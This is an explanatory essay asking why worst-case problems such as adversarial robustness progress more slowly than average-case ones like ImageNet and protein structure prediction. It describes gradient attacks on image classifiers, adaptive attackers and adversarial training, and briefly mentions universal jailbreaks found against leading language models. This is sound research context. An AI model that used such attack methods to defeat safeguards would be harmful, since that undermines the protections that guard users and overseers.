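# Worst-case and average-case objectives: why some precisely stated problems resist progress

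## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers score these programs in two broad ways. An average-case objective is the program's expected performance on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, which researchers can estimate by counting its mistakes on a large random sample. A worst-case objective is the program's score on whichever permitted input it handles worst. This difference may explain why machine learning has made quick progress on some precisely stated problems but not on others.

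In image classification, a program must name the main object in a photograph. In protein structure prediction, it must predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Both advanced fast once researchers applied deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In robust image classification, the program must still name the object after an opponent has altered the photograph slightly to fool it. All three are precisely stated problems, meaning that their inputs, permitted moves and criterion of success have formal definitions. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the advantages of early work on robust classification: a clear goal for the attacker, fairly simple models, a numerical limit on the attack and an obvious measure of success. Yet they call the problem "largely unsolved" after a decade of research.

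One explanation for why some precisely stated problems resist progress is the way solutions are scored. A program does well at image classification or protein structure prediction if it is right most of the time, but robust classification requires the right answer on every permitted alteration of the input, even if an opponent studies the program before choosing the alteration.

### Two scores for one classifier

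Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier $f$ gives. A loss function $L$ turns each answer into a penalty; in the simplest version a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. If images and labels come from a distribution $D$, the average-case risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

the expected penalty on a fresh draw. With the 0-or-1 penalty this is the error rate, and one minus the error rate is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right.

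For the version with an opponent, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the opponent alter the image before the penalty falls. Call the changes an attacker may make the perturbation set, $S$, and one such change $\delta$. The robust risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The objective takes the largest penalty that any permitted change produces on each image, then averages those penalties over the images. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) spells out the 0-or-1 case, in which an image gets a penalty of 1 if any permitted change makes the classifier wrong. An image therefore counts as a success only if the classifier is right for every permitted change. The words "for every" are the universal quantifier, and clean accuracy has no such quantifier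 within a single image.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the strongest known attack within the perturbation set. So it is a hybrid, an average over images and a worst case over the changes to each image. A classifier that withstands attack on half its test images scores 50%, and getting it to 60% counts as progress. A stricter demand gives no partial credit:

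$$f(x+\delta)=y \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and every } \delta\in S.$$

Under a worst-case objective, a classifier fails if it makes a single mistake on any input. Even without an attacker, the best image classifiers fail by this standard, because they mislabel some unaltered photographs. In the tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter call the results on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, a "home run" for machine learning, and then ask what a low fraction of test mistakes means. It means that the classifier succeeds on average. Safeguards on language models are closer to the worst-case objective because, as Rando and colleagues note, they aim to ensure that harmful outputs never occur.

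The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a classifier gets every unaltered image right but errs on exactly one in a million permitted variants of each. Its error rate on a randomly chosen variant of a randomly chosen image is 0.0001%, but its robust error is 100%, because every image has some variant that fools it. CIFAR-10, a widely used research dataset, consists of colour photographs 32 pixels square, or 3,072 brightness values per image. If an attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, each can take up to 17 values, and one photograph has up to $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. For a photograph with that many variants, the number that fool the classifier would still have about 3,774 digits.

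Random testing would be a poor way to find those failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. Testing it on a million random choices would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure. Whether such a system is good enough depends on who picks the inputs. Robey and colleagues propose a middle course between worst-case and average-case objectives, which ignores failures if they fill less than a chosen fraction of the perturbation set. With that fraction at 1%, the toy classifier's error drops from 100% to zero. Ignoring those failures would be sensible if the danger were random noise, but not if someone were searching for the one bad variant.

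### How an attacker finds the bad variant

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such examples in deep networks, found by searching for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error. The change was hardly visible, and it could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After an alteration that people can hardly see, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from pairs of images that look identical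 to the human eye but get different labels.

The usual perturbation set for images limits how far any single pixel value may move, commonly to 8/255 of the brightness range. This limit is a proxy for "looks the same to a person", and other tasks call for other limits. Someone disguising malware, for instance, can change any amount of the file as long as the malware still works.

The attack itself borrows the machinery of training. To train a network, a programmer computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each of the network's parameters the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little, and then nudges all the parameters the other way. To attack the network, one leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and nudges the pixels so that the loss goes up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) does this in a single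 step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the full allowance $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss more. If the network behaves roughly linearly near $x$, the loss rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An image has thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to see can together raise the loss enough to cause a wrong answer. In one of the 2014 tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

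A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and, after each one, moves the image back into the perturbation set if it has left it. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks don't find. Because an attack can miss the true maximum, the robust accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the true value.

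Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the model's error. In each round, the programmer attacks a batch of labelled images using the current network, then updates the parameters so that the network gives the correct labels to the altered images. The update changes the network, so the next round needs new attacks. In the formula for robust risk, the attack approximates the inner maximum and the parameter update lowers the outer average. If the true robust risk fell to near zero, permitted attacks would succeed on almost no images, whatever method the attacker used. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that secure neural networks were within reach, based on results that included a CIFAR-10 classifier with 46% accuracy under strong attack.

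### Who moves last

Whether an opponent makes the problem a worst-case one depends on who moves first. If the attacker goes first and commits to one method of altering images, the defender still faces an average-case problem over the altered images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack method that ignores the defender's model amounts to a probability distribution over inputs. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them.

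An adaptive adversary sees the defence and then chooses inputs tailored to it. The harmful inputs change whenever the model does, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn from. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires an adaptive attack to come after the defender has completely specified the defence, and a new attack to follow any later repair and take it into account. The paper also suggests running several attacks and averaging the most damaging result for each image, which keeps the maximum inside the average, as in the formula.

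An example in Carlini's talk shows how much the order can matter. A defence presented at a leading security conference had about 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its measured accuracy rose under its designers' own attack. Carlini reasoned that if raising the loss made the classifier more accurate, lowering the loss should make it less accurate. Changing one character in the attack code brought accuracy down to 5%. The designers had tested with an attack that did not fit their defence, and a person who looked at the defence first saw how to change the attack.

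Security researchers normally assume the attacker has this knowledge. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the same standard to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They measure a defence by the strongest attacker it could face, with no artificial cap on computing power.

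If a classifier is right on every permitted input, it does not matter how an adversary chooses the input or how much the adversary knows. The adversary matters in practice because nobody can check all $17^{3072}$ variants, so the score used in practice depends on how hard and how cleverly somebody has searched for errors. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack exists, and a failed attack shows only that one attempt failed. A certificate would settle the matter, because it is a checkable proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

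### What "precise" can mean

People who call a problem precise may mean that it has any of three properties. The task may have a formal definition, so two competent people would agree on whether an answer counts as a solution. The score may be quick to compute, so a researcher with a new idea learns within hours or days whether it helped. Or the score may match what people want, so a system with a high score is also useful. All three example problems have formal definitions, but they differ in the other two properties.

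| Problem | Formal definition | Cost of computing the score | Match with what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Yes | Low: compare answers with stored labels | Good for photographs like those in the test set |
| Protein structure prediction | Yes | Low once a laboratory has determined the true structure, which can take long | Good |
| Robust image classification | Yes | Exact score usually out of reach; attacks supply an estimate | Partial: real attackers need not respect the pixel limit |

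The bottom row is a reason not to treat the three problems as a clean experiment. To illustrate the match with human aims, Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and tries to evade an automatic copyright check. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it, and has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of the original. Carlini and colleagues agree that the pixel limit represents real threats poorly, but they defend it as an exercise because a model that fails against such restricted attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

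Carlini says in the talk that two days are enough to tell whether a proposed defence against adversarial examples works, since anyone who can train a model can also attack it. The 2019 guide, of which Carlini is the first author, says that the exact worst-case loss is usually intractable. These statements are compatible. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, and a competent attacker can often find one quickly if the defence is weak. Confirming that a defence works requires ruling out all attacks, so researchers may never be quite sure of a good one.

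### The claim in a form that evidence can test

The claim is that, with precision held fixed, a universal quantifier plus an adaptive adversary predicts slower progress. Holding precision fixed means comparing problems that are alike in all three properties, or as nearly alike as real problems allow. A reasonable measure of progress is the share of the remaining error that researchers remove each year. The best comparisons keep the task and the data the same and change only the scoring rule. Worst-case problems that researchers solved quickly would count against the claim, as would many equally precise average-case problems that stalled for as long as worst-case ones.

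The claim has rivals, and each could produce the same record of slow progress without the quantifier doing any work.

- Costly measurement: research crawls wherever a trustworthy score is slow or expensive to get, whatever the score happens to measure.
- Too little data, compute or effort: robust classification may simply need more training images, larger networks or more researchers than it has had.
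- A hidden flaw in the problem statement: the perturbation set may permit changes that really do alter what the picture shows, in which case nobody could reach a perfect score.

Difficulty of measurement is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the claim, because the universal quantifier is itself a cause of that difficulty. An average can be estimated from a sample, but finding a maximum over a vast set requires a search that may miss it. If worst-case problems progress slowly only because their scores are so hard to compute, the claim is right that they progress slowly, but the reason is the difficulty of measurement. Separating the two explanations requires worst-case problems whose scores are easy to compute exactly, and average-case problems whose scores are very hard to compute.

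### Who has argued something like this

The fullest earlier statement comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). FAR.AI disputed a common assumption among safety researchers that systems would become robust by themselves as they grew more capable. It thought worst-case robustness might well continue to lag behind average-case capability. The best clean accuracy on ImageNet at the time was 91.0%. The best certified accuracy, the share of images a classifier is certified to label correctly, was 77.8% for very small perturbations and 54.6% for perturbations three times as large, which people still could not see. The lower figure was below the 62% clean accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. FAR.AI also pointed to Go, where its researchers had trained an opponent that beat a superhuman program in 97% of games.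 They had chosen Go because they expected Go programs to be hard to exploit, since their whole purpose is to resist opponents.

The essay's subjective guesses were a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. "Solved" meant only that attackers could not in practice exploit a system to catastrophic effect, which FAR.AI intended as a low bar. The essay also gives reasons for hope. More capable systems are often somewhat more robust. A decade of academic work is small compared with what governments and companies might spend once much of the economy depends on AI. Cryptography also went through a long era of broken ciphers before it produced ones that have held. The argument about spending is another form of the rival explanation based on effort, and FAR.AI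 did not try to separate it from the effect of the worst-case score. To help with this, it proposed plotting clean and robust performance against model size and data to see which curve is steeper.

In a talk to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, Carlini makes a similar case. The objective in robust classification was about as simple as objectives get (label the picture as it was labelled before), yet after some nine thousand papers in ten years the best results had levelled off. A shortage of effort alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality, and Carlini is scathing about some of them. Carlini also wonders whether the problem was too hard as posed, with an attacker who has complete access to the model and may alter any pixel, and advises the audience to choose problems that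 do not contain adversarial examples as a special case.

Rando and colleagues also distinguish average from worst case for language models, and they see possible progress against average-case vulnerabilities but barely any in worst-case security. They attribute much of the difficulty to lost precision, since "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker's options have no clear bound. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, credits machine learning with high average-case performance on tasks whose objectives are simple to specify, which combines average-case performance and precision in one claim. In a later survey, *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025) contrasts scores of 90% or more on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test on which models had barely beaten guessing in 2023, with universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in two leading language models within a week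 or two of testing. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful requests. A multiple-choice test has an answer key and "harmful" does not, so the two results differ in precision as well as in whether they concern the average or the worst case.

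## How fast each problem moved

Image classification, protein structure prediction and robust classification each have years of public scores. We can use these scores to measure how much faster the average-case problems progressed, and to check how much the answer depends on the years and problems chosen.

### ImageNet

Starting in 2010, programs competed each year to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose stored label was not among the program's five guesses. Programs were allowed five guesses because many photographs show more than one thing. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, the first deep network to win, cut it to 16.4%. Deep networks won every year after that, with errors of 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015.

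Researchers have since mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows a single guess. AlexNet's was about 62%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best published figure for each year: 80.6% in 2018, 87.5% in 2019, 90.2% in 2020, 91.0% in 2022 and still 91.0% in 2024. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models, has trimmed the lists behind these figures, so the earlier figures may be too low.

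### Protein structure

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has measured progress in predicting protein structure every two years since 1994. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 round, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that several groups in the early 1990s reported successes that may have come from "predicting" structures they already knew. CASP's organisers therefore release the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and in some cases not yet finished. Research groups submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the laboratory's structures without knowing which group made which prediction.

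Since 1998 the usual score has been GDT-TS, the global distance test. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. If $P_d$ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), then

$$\text{GDT-TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}.$$

A prediction with 40% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70. A predictor gets credit for every atom that is nearly in place, even if others are far off. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues put a largely random model at about 20 and one with the right overall shape at about 50. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a structure built from laboratory data.

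According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a newly solved structure picked at random would usually be easier to predict than most CASP targets. But nobody chooses the targets to expose a particular program's errors, so CASP is an average-case test on a difficult set of proteins.

Progress was slow for a long time. In the first round, predictions for the hardest targets, those with no known relative to copy from, were essentially random. Predictions improved in the rounds up to 2002, mostly because better search tools found more distant relatives of the target. Overall progress then nearly stopped until 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

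Researchers got past this impasse by using evidence from evolution. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across many related species, they probably touch in the folded structure. From about 2010, statistical methods became better at separating direct contacts from indirect correlations, and in 2017 researchers showed that deep learning could infer contacts, and even distances, from fewer related sequences. In the 2018 round, the best scores on hard targets rose from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind's program AlphaFold came first, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

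In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4 over all targets. Its median on the most difficult ones was 87, according to MobiHealthNews' *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy*. One assessor said the group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas and colleagues could check using a receptor whose structure they had failed to work out from their own X-ray data for almost ten years, so there was no answer for anyone to copy. Starting from AlphaFold2's prediction, they solved it readily.

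Scores for single proteins have hardly improved since, because there is little room left for improvement. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024. They think most predictions now agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that in the 2024 round, no group's best predictions had the wrong overall fold for any target.

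The latest round, CASP17, took predictions in the summer of 2026 and ended with a conference in Rome. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins. They give rankings but no scores. It is hard to tell from rankings alone whether accuracy has risen since 2024, and for single proteins it had little room to rise.

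### CIFAR-10 under attack

This record starts in 2017 with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached against changes of up to 8/255. Later models for the same task are listed on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose maintainers test each one with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that the record rose from 70.69% to 71.07% in 2023 and that their own network raised it to 74%. MeanSparse, another 2024 model, reached 75.28%.

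MeanSparse still held the record when Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026. Its list for this perturbation size had 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, and their average robust accuracy was 53.4%.

### Counting halvings

Percentage points are a poor common measure for these records. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 29 points between 2017 and 2024, a gain that no classifier already at 80% could make. A fairer method is to count how often the error halved. If it fall from $e_0$ to $e_1$ in $t$ years, then

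$$\text{halvings}=\log_2\frac{e_0}{e_1},\qquad \text{years per halving}=\frac{t}{\log_2(e_0/e_1)}.$$

The error on robust CIFAR-10 fell from 100 − 46 = 54% in 2017 to 100 − 75.28 = 24.72% in 2024, a factor of 2.18. Since $\log_2 2.18$ is 1.13, the error halved 1.13 times in seven years, or once every 6.2 years.

ImageNet's top-5 error fell from 28.2% to 3.6% in five years, a ratio of 7.8, or almost exactly three halvings. For protein structure, the distance from a perfect GDT-TS of 100 can stand in for an error rate, since the field has none as such. On the hardest targets, this distance fell from about 60 in 2016 to 13 in 2020, a ratio of 4.6, or 2.2 halvings in four years.

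| Record | Years | Error at start and end | Halvings | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2010–2015 | 28.2% → 3.6% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2012–2022 | 38% → 9% | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Protein structure, hardest targets | 2016–2020 | 60 → 13 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Protein structure, hardest targets | 1994–2020 | 80 → 13 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | 2017–2024 | 54% → 24.7% | 1.1 | 6.2 |

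These figures are rough. The 2016 protein scores are the best any group achieved, while the 2020 scores are the median for a single program. The 46% from 2017 was measured with an older attack than the one RobustBench uses. A stronger attack might have lowered it, which would make progress since then look slightly faster.

At their quickest, errors on ImageNet and in protein structure prediction halved about three and a half times as fast as errors on robust CIFAR-10. The difference is real but smaller than the usual contrast between "solved" and "unsolved" suggests, and it shrinks considerably with a different score. With one guess per ImageNet photograph, the error took 4.8 years to halve, not far from the 6.2 years for robust classification. The one-guess score is harsh because a program loses the point for naming a second object that is in the photograph, and some of the remaining 9%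 error may be impossible to remove.

Robust CIFAR-10 probably has some irremovable error as well. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy cannot go much above 90%, because some attacks change what the picture shows. Excluding that 10%, the error fell from 44% to 14.7%, and the halving time drops to 4.4 years. The same correction shortens the halving time for protein structure to 1.4 years, because the distance from a best possible score of 95 fell from 55 to 8. Progress on robust classification is still about three times slower.

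### When to start the clock

Progress on protein structure prediction looks fast only when measured from 2016. In 1994, predictions for the hardest targets were about as good as random. GDT-TS did not exist yet, but random models score around 20 on it, which implies an error of about 80. By 2016 the error had fallen to about 60, a rate at which halving it would take 53 years. From 1994 to 2020, the error halved every 9.9 years on average, which is slower than in robust classification.

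There is still a decent argument for starting in 2016. The puzzle concerns how problems moved once researchers applied deep learning to them, which for protein structure happened only shortly before the 2018 round. Robust classification has no such slow early period to leave out, since researchers first found adversarial examples in deep networks. Its rate also depends much less on the starting date. An undefended network gets almost nothing right under a strong attack of this size, so a reasonable starting point is an error of 100% in 2013, the year of the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks. That gives one halving every 5.5 years.

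But if protein structure was slow for 22 years because the right method had not arrived, the same may be true of robust classification. Someone drawing up the same table in 2016 would have put protein structure at the bottom, well below anything in the robustness record, and would have been badly wrong about the next four years. DeepMind (2020) described the advance as coming decades before many people in the field would have expected it.

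Lupas and colleagues credit decades of work and many billions of dollars of public money with producing the data that AlphaFold2 needed, so part of the later speed came from work done during the slow years. It is hard to say whether robustness researchers have built up anything similar. They have better attacks and a shared leaderboard, but nothing as obviously useful as a public archive of solved protein structures.

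### Problems picked in hindsight

People cite ImageNet and protein structure because those problems went well, so their success doesn't show that average-case problems generally succeed. A proper test would start with a list of precisely stated problems, drawn up in advance by someone with no stake in the answer, and track what happened to each.

CASP comes fairly close to providing such a list. Its organisers run several categories, each with hidden answers and numerical scores, and none has an opponent that adapts to the predictor. Not all of them moved quickly after 2020, which suggests that an average-case score is not enough for fast progress. Predicting the structure of single proteins is nearly solved. For complexes of several proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a huge gain in 2022 and an average score of about 0.8 by 2024, on a scale where 1 means that every contact between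 the proteins is right. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules sit on a protein improved but often fell short of experimental accuracy.

In 2022 the organisers added RNA, the chemical relative of DNA that cells use to carry and regulate genetic information, hoping that the methods that worked for proteins would carry over. Predictions for the 42 targets in 2024 showed no apparent improvement on 2022. Where no related structure was available to copy, almost all predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods based on physics. Predictors usually got the standard base pairs right, the ones that hold a double helix together, but mostly missed the unusual ones. For one molecule, the closest prediction had none of the six unusual pairs found in the laboratory and included one that was not there.

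The problem was still open going into the 2026 round. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), the organisers' page for that round, says that both deep learning and classical methods fail badly on RNA and DNA without a related structure, despite claims that deep learning had solved the problem, but that new methods are appearing quickly. By 2024, RNA had been in CASP for only two rounds, but researchers had already worked on physics-based prediction for years before that and had their own series of blind challenges.

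Progress has also been slow on predicting how an antibody binds to a virus or other target. Matching mutations helped predict the structures of single proteins, but an antibody and its target lack them because they have not evolved together over long periods. One group did well in 2024 by combining physics-based docking with many AlphaFold runs, but it scored poorly on three of the eight targets. The organisers call the category a major failure area for deep learning and gave it its own section in 2026.

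So an average-case score does not guarantee quick progress, even among problems with the same kind of scoring and many of the same researchers. The difference between the CASP categories seems to be data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason for the trouble with RNA is that the public archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. This supports the rival explanation that problems stall for lack of data, and it means that slow progress alone is not enough to conclude that a worst-case score is the cause.

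A weaker form of the claim survives, in which an average-case score may allow fast progress when the data are available, while a worst-case score keeps progress slow even then. CIFAR-10 has a full set of labels, and generative models can supply as many extra training images as the budget allows. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. A lack of examples, in the ordinary sense, is therefore a less plausible explanation for slow progress on CIFAR-10 than on RNA. The weaker claim can't be tested on CASP's categories, because none of them has a worst-case score.

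This list is also affected by selection. The organisers of the 2026 round chose categories in which deep learning had not yet succeeded, so counting those categories would make progress on average-case problems look slower than it was. The 2024 round is the better sample, although its organisers also added some categories because they were open problems.

### How many people were trying

The available counts do not support the explanation that robust classification moved slowly because fewer people worked on it. Nearly 100 groups took part in the 2020 round of CASP, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP14*. In 2024, 110 groups entered 200 methods, and the Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists 269 registered groups for 2026. One laboratory can register several times (the top three "groups" for single proteins in 2024 all came from one), so the 269 is more comparable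 to the 200 methods than to the 110 groups. RobustBench's 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accumulated over seven years, understate the size of the field, because a leaderboard lists only models that somebody trained, published and had accepted, and most work on adversarial examples never produces one.

Counts of papers, however, suggest that adversarial robustness received more attention. Carlini's figure for papers on adversarial examples is about 9,000. In September 2025, Kryshtafovych and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for "deep learning" together with "protein structure" and found just over 3,500. Neither figure matches its benchmark well, because many of the 9,000 papers have nothing to do with CIFAR-10 and PubMed leaves out much of computer science. Even so, the counts would have to be very wrong for robustness to be the neglected field.

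The number of entrants explains little of the progress in predicting protein structure. The leap in 2020 came from one group out of about a hundred. *Protein Structure Prediction* reports results on another measure of similarity, the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold2 averaged 0.91 on that year's targets, and the next best of the methods compared averaged 0.74. On the hardest targets the scores were 0.84 and 0.61. The leap seems to have depended on a well-funded team with a new design, which a count of papers or entrants would miss. This evidence therefore leaves open FAR.AI's suggestion that much heavier spending by companies might solve robustness.

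### The silence after 2024

The robustness record has not changed since 2024, but progress was not obviously slowing when the entries stopped. From 2017 to 2023 the error fell from 54% to 28.9%, a rate of one halving every 6.7 years. In the following year it fell to 24.7%, a rate that would halve it every 4.4 years, though a single year is a noisy measure.

Cost is one possible reason for the halt. After training on those 300 million images, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that it was impractical to go far beyond their own result by scale alone. That conclusion could discourage anyone without a large computing budget, in which case the halt does reflect a financial difficulty.

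Researchers may also have moved to other problems. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, describes about a dozen methods and benchmarks for attacking language models and the software agents built on them, most only a few years old. That is consistent with a move away from small photographs. But of the six works from 2025 and 2026 among the survey's nine main sources, at least three still deal with image classifiers, and these examine whether existing robustness scores are trustworthy or how to measure them with less computation. Some researchers evidently kept working on images but stopped trying to beat the record. Nine hand-picked sources are too few to show how many left, and a yearly count of papers on each subject would be much better evidence.

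A leaderboard can also stop changing because researchers stop submitting to it. ImageNet's best one-guess accuracy did not change between 2022 and 2024 either, and there researchers had clearly lost interest in gaining another half a point. If nobody could have improved on 75.28% by 2026, the halving time for robust CIFAR-10 rises from 6.2 to 8.0 years. That assumption is hard to justify because it is unclear how many people tried, so the seven years up to 2024 are a better guide to the problem's difficulty.

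## The same task scored on average and under attack

Photographs and proteins differ in many ways besides their scoring, so their halving times are weak evidence about the effect of scoring. Scoring the same task both on average and under attack gives a closer comparison. Researchers have done this for photographs and for the board game Go, but it is much harder to do for proteins.

### ImageNet with an attacker

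The robust version of ImageNet uses the same photographs and 1,000 categories as the ordinary one. The attacker may usually change each pixel value by up to 4/255, half the allowance on CIFAR-10. Bunzel analysed 30 classifiers that researchers published for this version between 2019 and 2024. The most robust of them, a MeanSparse network, labels 78.8% of unaltered photographs correctly and 62.1% under attack. The best ordinary classifier labels 91.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. The best score under attack in 2024 was roughly the same as AlexNet's score on unaltered photographs in 2012. The MeanSparse network's error rate under attack, 37.9%, would have to halve about 2.1 times to match the best ordinary classifier's 9.0% on unaltered photographs.

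The 28.9 points between 91.0% and 62.1% have two sources. The robust network is worse than the best ordinary one even when nobody attacks it, which accounts for 12.2 points. The other 16.7 points come from photographs that it labels correctly until an attacker alters them. The same split is possible for the other settings that Bunzel covers:

| Photographs and attack limit | Best ordinary classifier | Most robust classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, under attack | Points lost before any attack | Points lost to the attack |
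|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 6 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21 | 30 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12 | 17 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of 10. The best ordinary classifier scores 3.4 points lower on CIFAR-100, while the most robust classifier scores 30.5 points lower under attack, with the same limit on how much the attack can change each pixel value. So a change that barely affects the average-case score can make the task much harder under attack.

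### The price of robustness on ordinary photographs

Comparing robust classifiers with the best ordinary ones overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy before any attack, because the best ordinary classifiers also have newer designs, and some learned from huge outside collections of images. Bunzel therefore compared each robust classifier with an ordinarily trained network of the same design as well. On ImageNet, the robust classifiers averaged 17.9 points below the best ordinary classifier but only 8.5 below their own counterparts. One beat its counterpart by 0.4 points, and the largest shortfall was 20.5 points.

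The 8.5-point gap may be a little low because Bunzel took many of the counterparts' scores from networks trained with an older recipe, and better recipes now exist for the same designs. The matching is rougher on the CIFAR datasets, where many robust designs have no published ordinary score and Bunzel substituted a related design. The average gap on these datasets ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the limit on total change to 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

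The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet classifiers from 2019 averaged 62.6% on unaltered photographs, 25 points below the best ordinary classifier of that year. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, 13.7 points below the best ordinary one. The gap shrank partly because the record for ordinary classifiers stopped rising in 2022.

The ordinary and robust versions of ImageNet share their photographs, labels and categories, so neither a vaguer goal nor a shortage of labelled pictures can explain the gap between them. But the robust version adds two things at once, the requirement to succeed on every allowed input and an attack that adapts to the classifier. A fixed set of difficult photographs adds only difficulty. Two examples are ImageNet-A, which collects photographs that fooled one particular network, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and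 similar damage. Both are still average-case tests, because nobody chooses new pictures after seeing the next classifier. The contrast between fixed and adaptive tests is sharper in Go, where researchers ran both old and new attackers against later defences.

### Why proteins do not give a clean pair

An attacker could search for the few amino acids to replace in a protein's sequence that would most change its predicted structure. Replacing exactly two amino acids in a sequence of 300 gives about 16 million variants to search.

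Wrong answers are harder to identify for proteins than for images. The limit on pixel changes is meant to keep the correct label the same, and for most photographs it does. No such limit exists for proteins. Many small changes barely affect a protein's shape, but some make it misfold or settle into another shape. A large change in the prediction may therefore be a serious error, or it may correctly reflect a change in the real protein. A prediction that stays the same can also be wrong if the real structure has changed.

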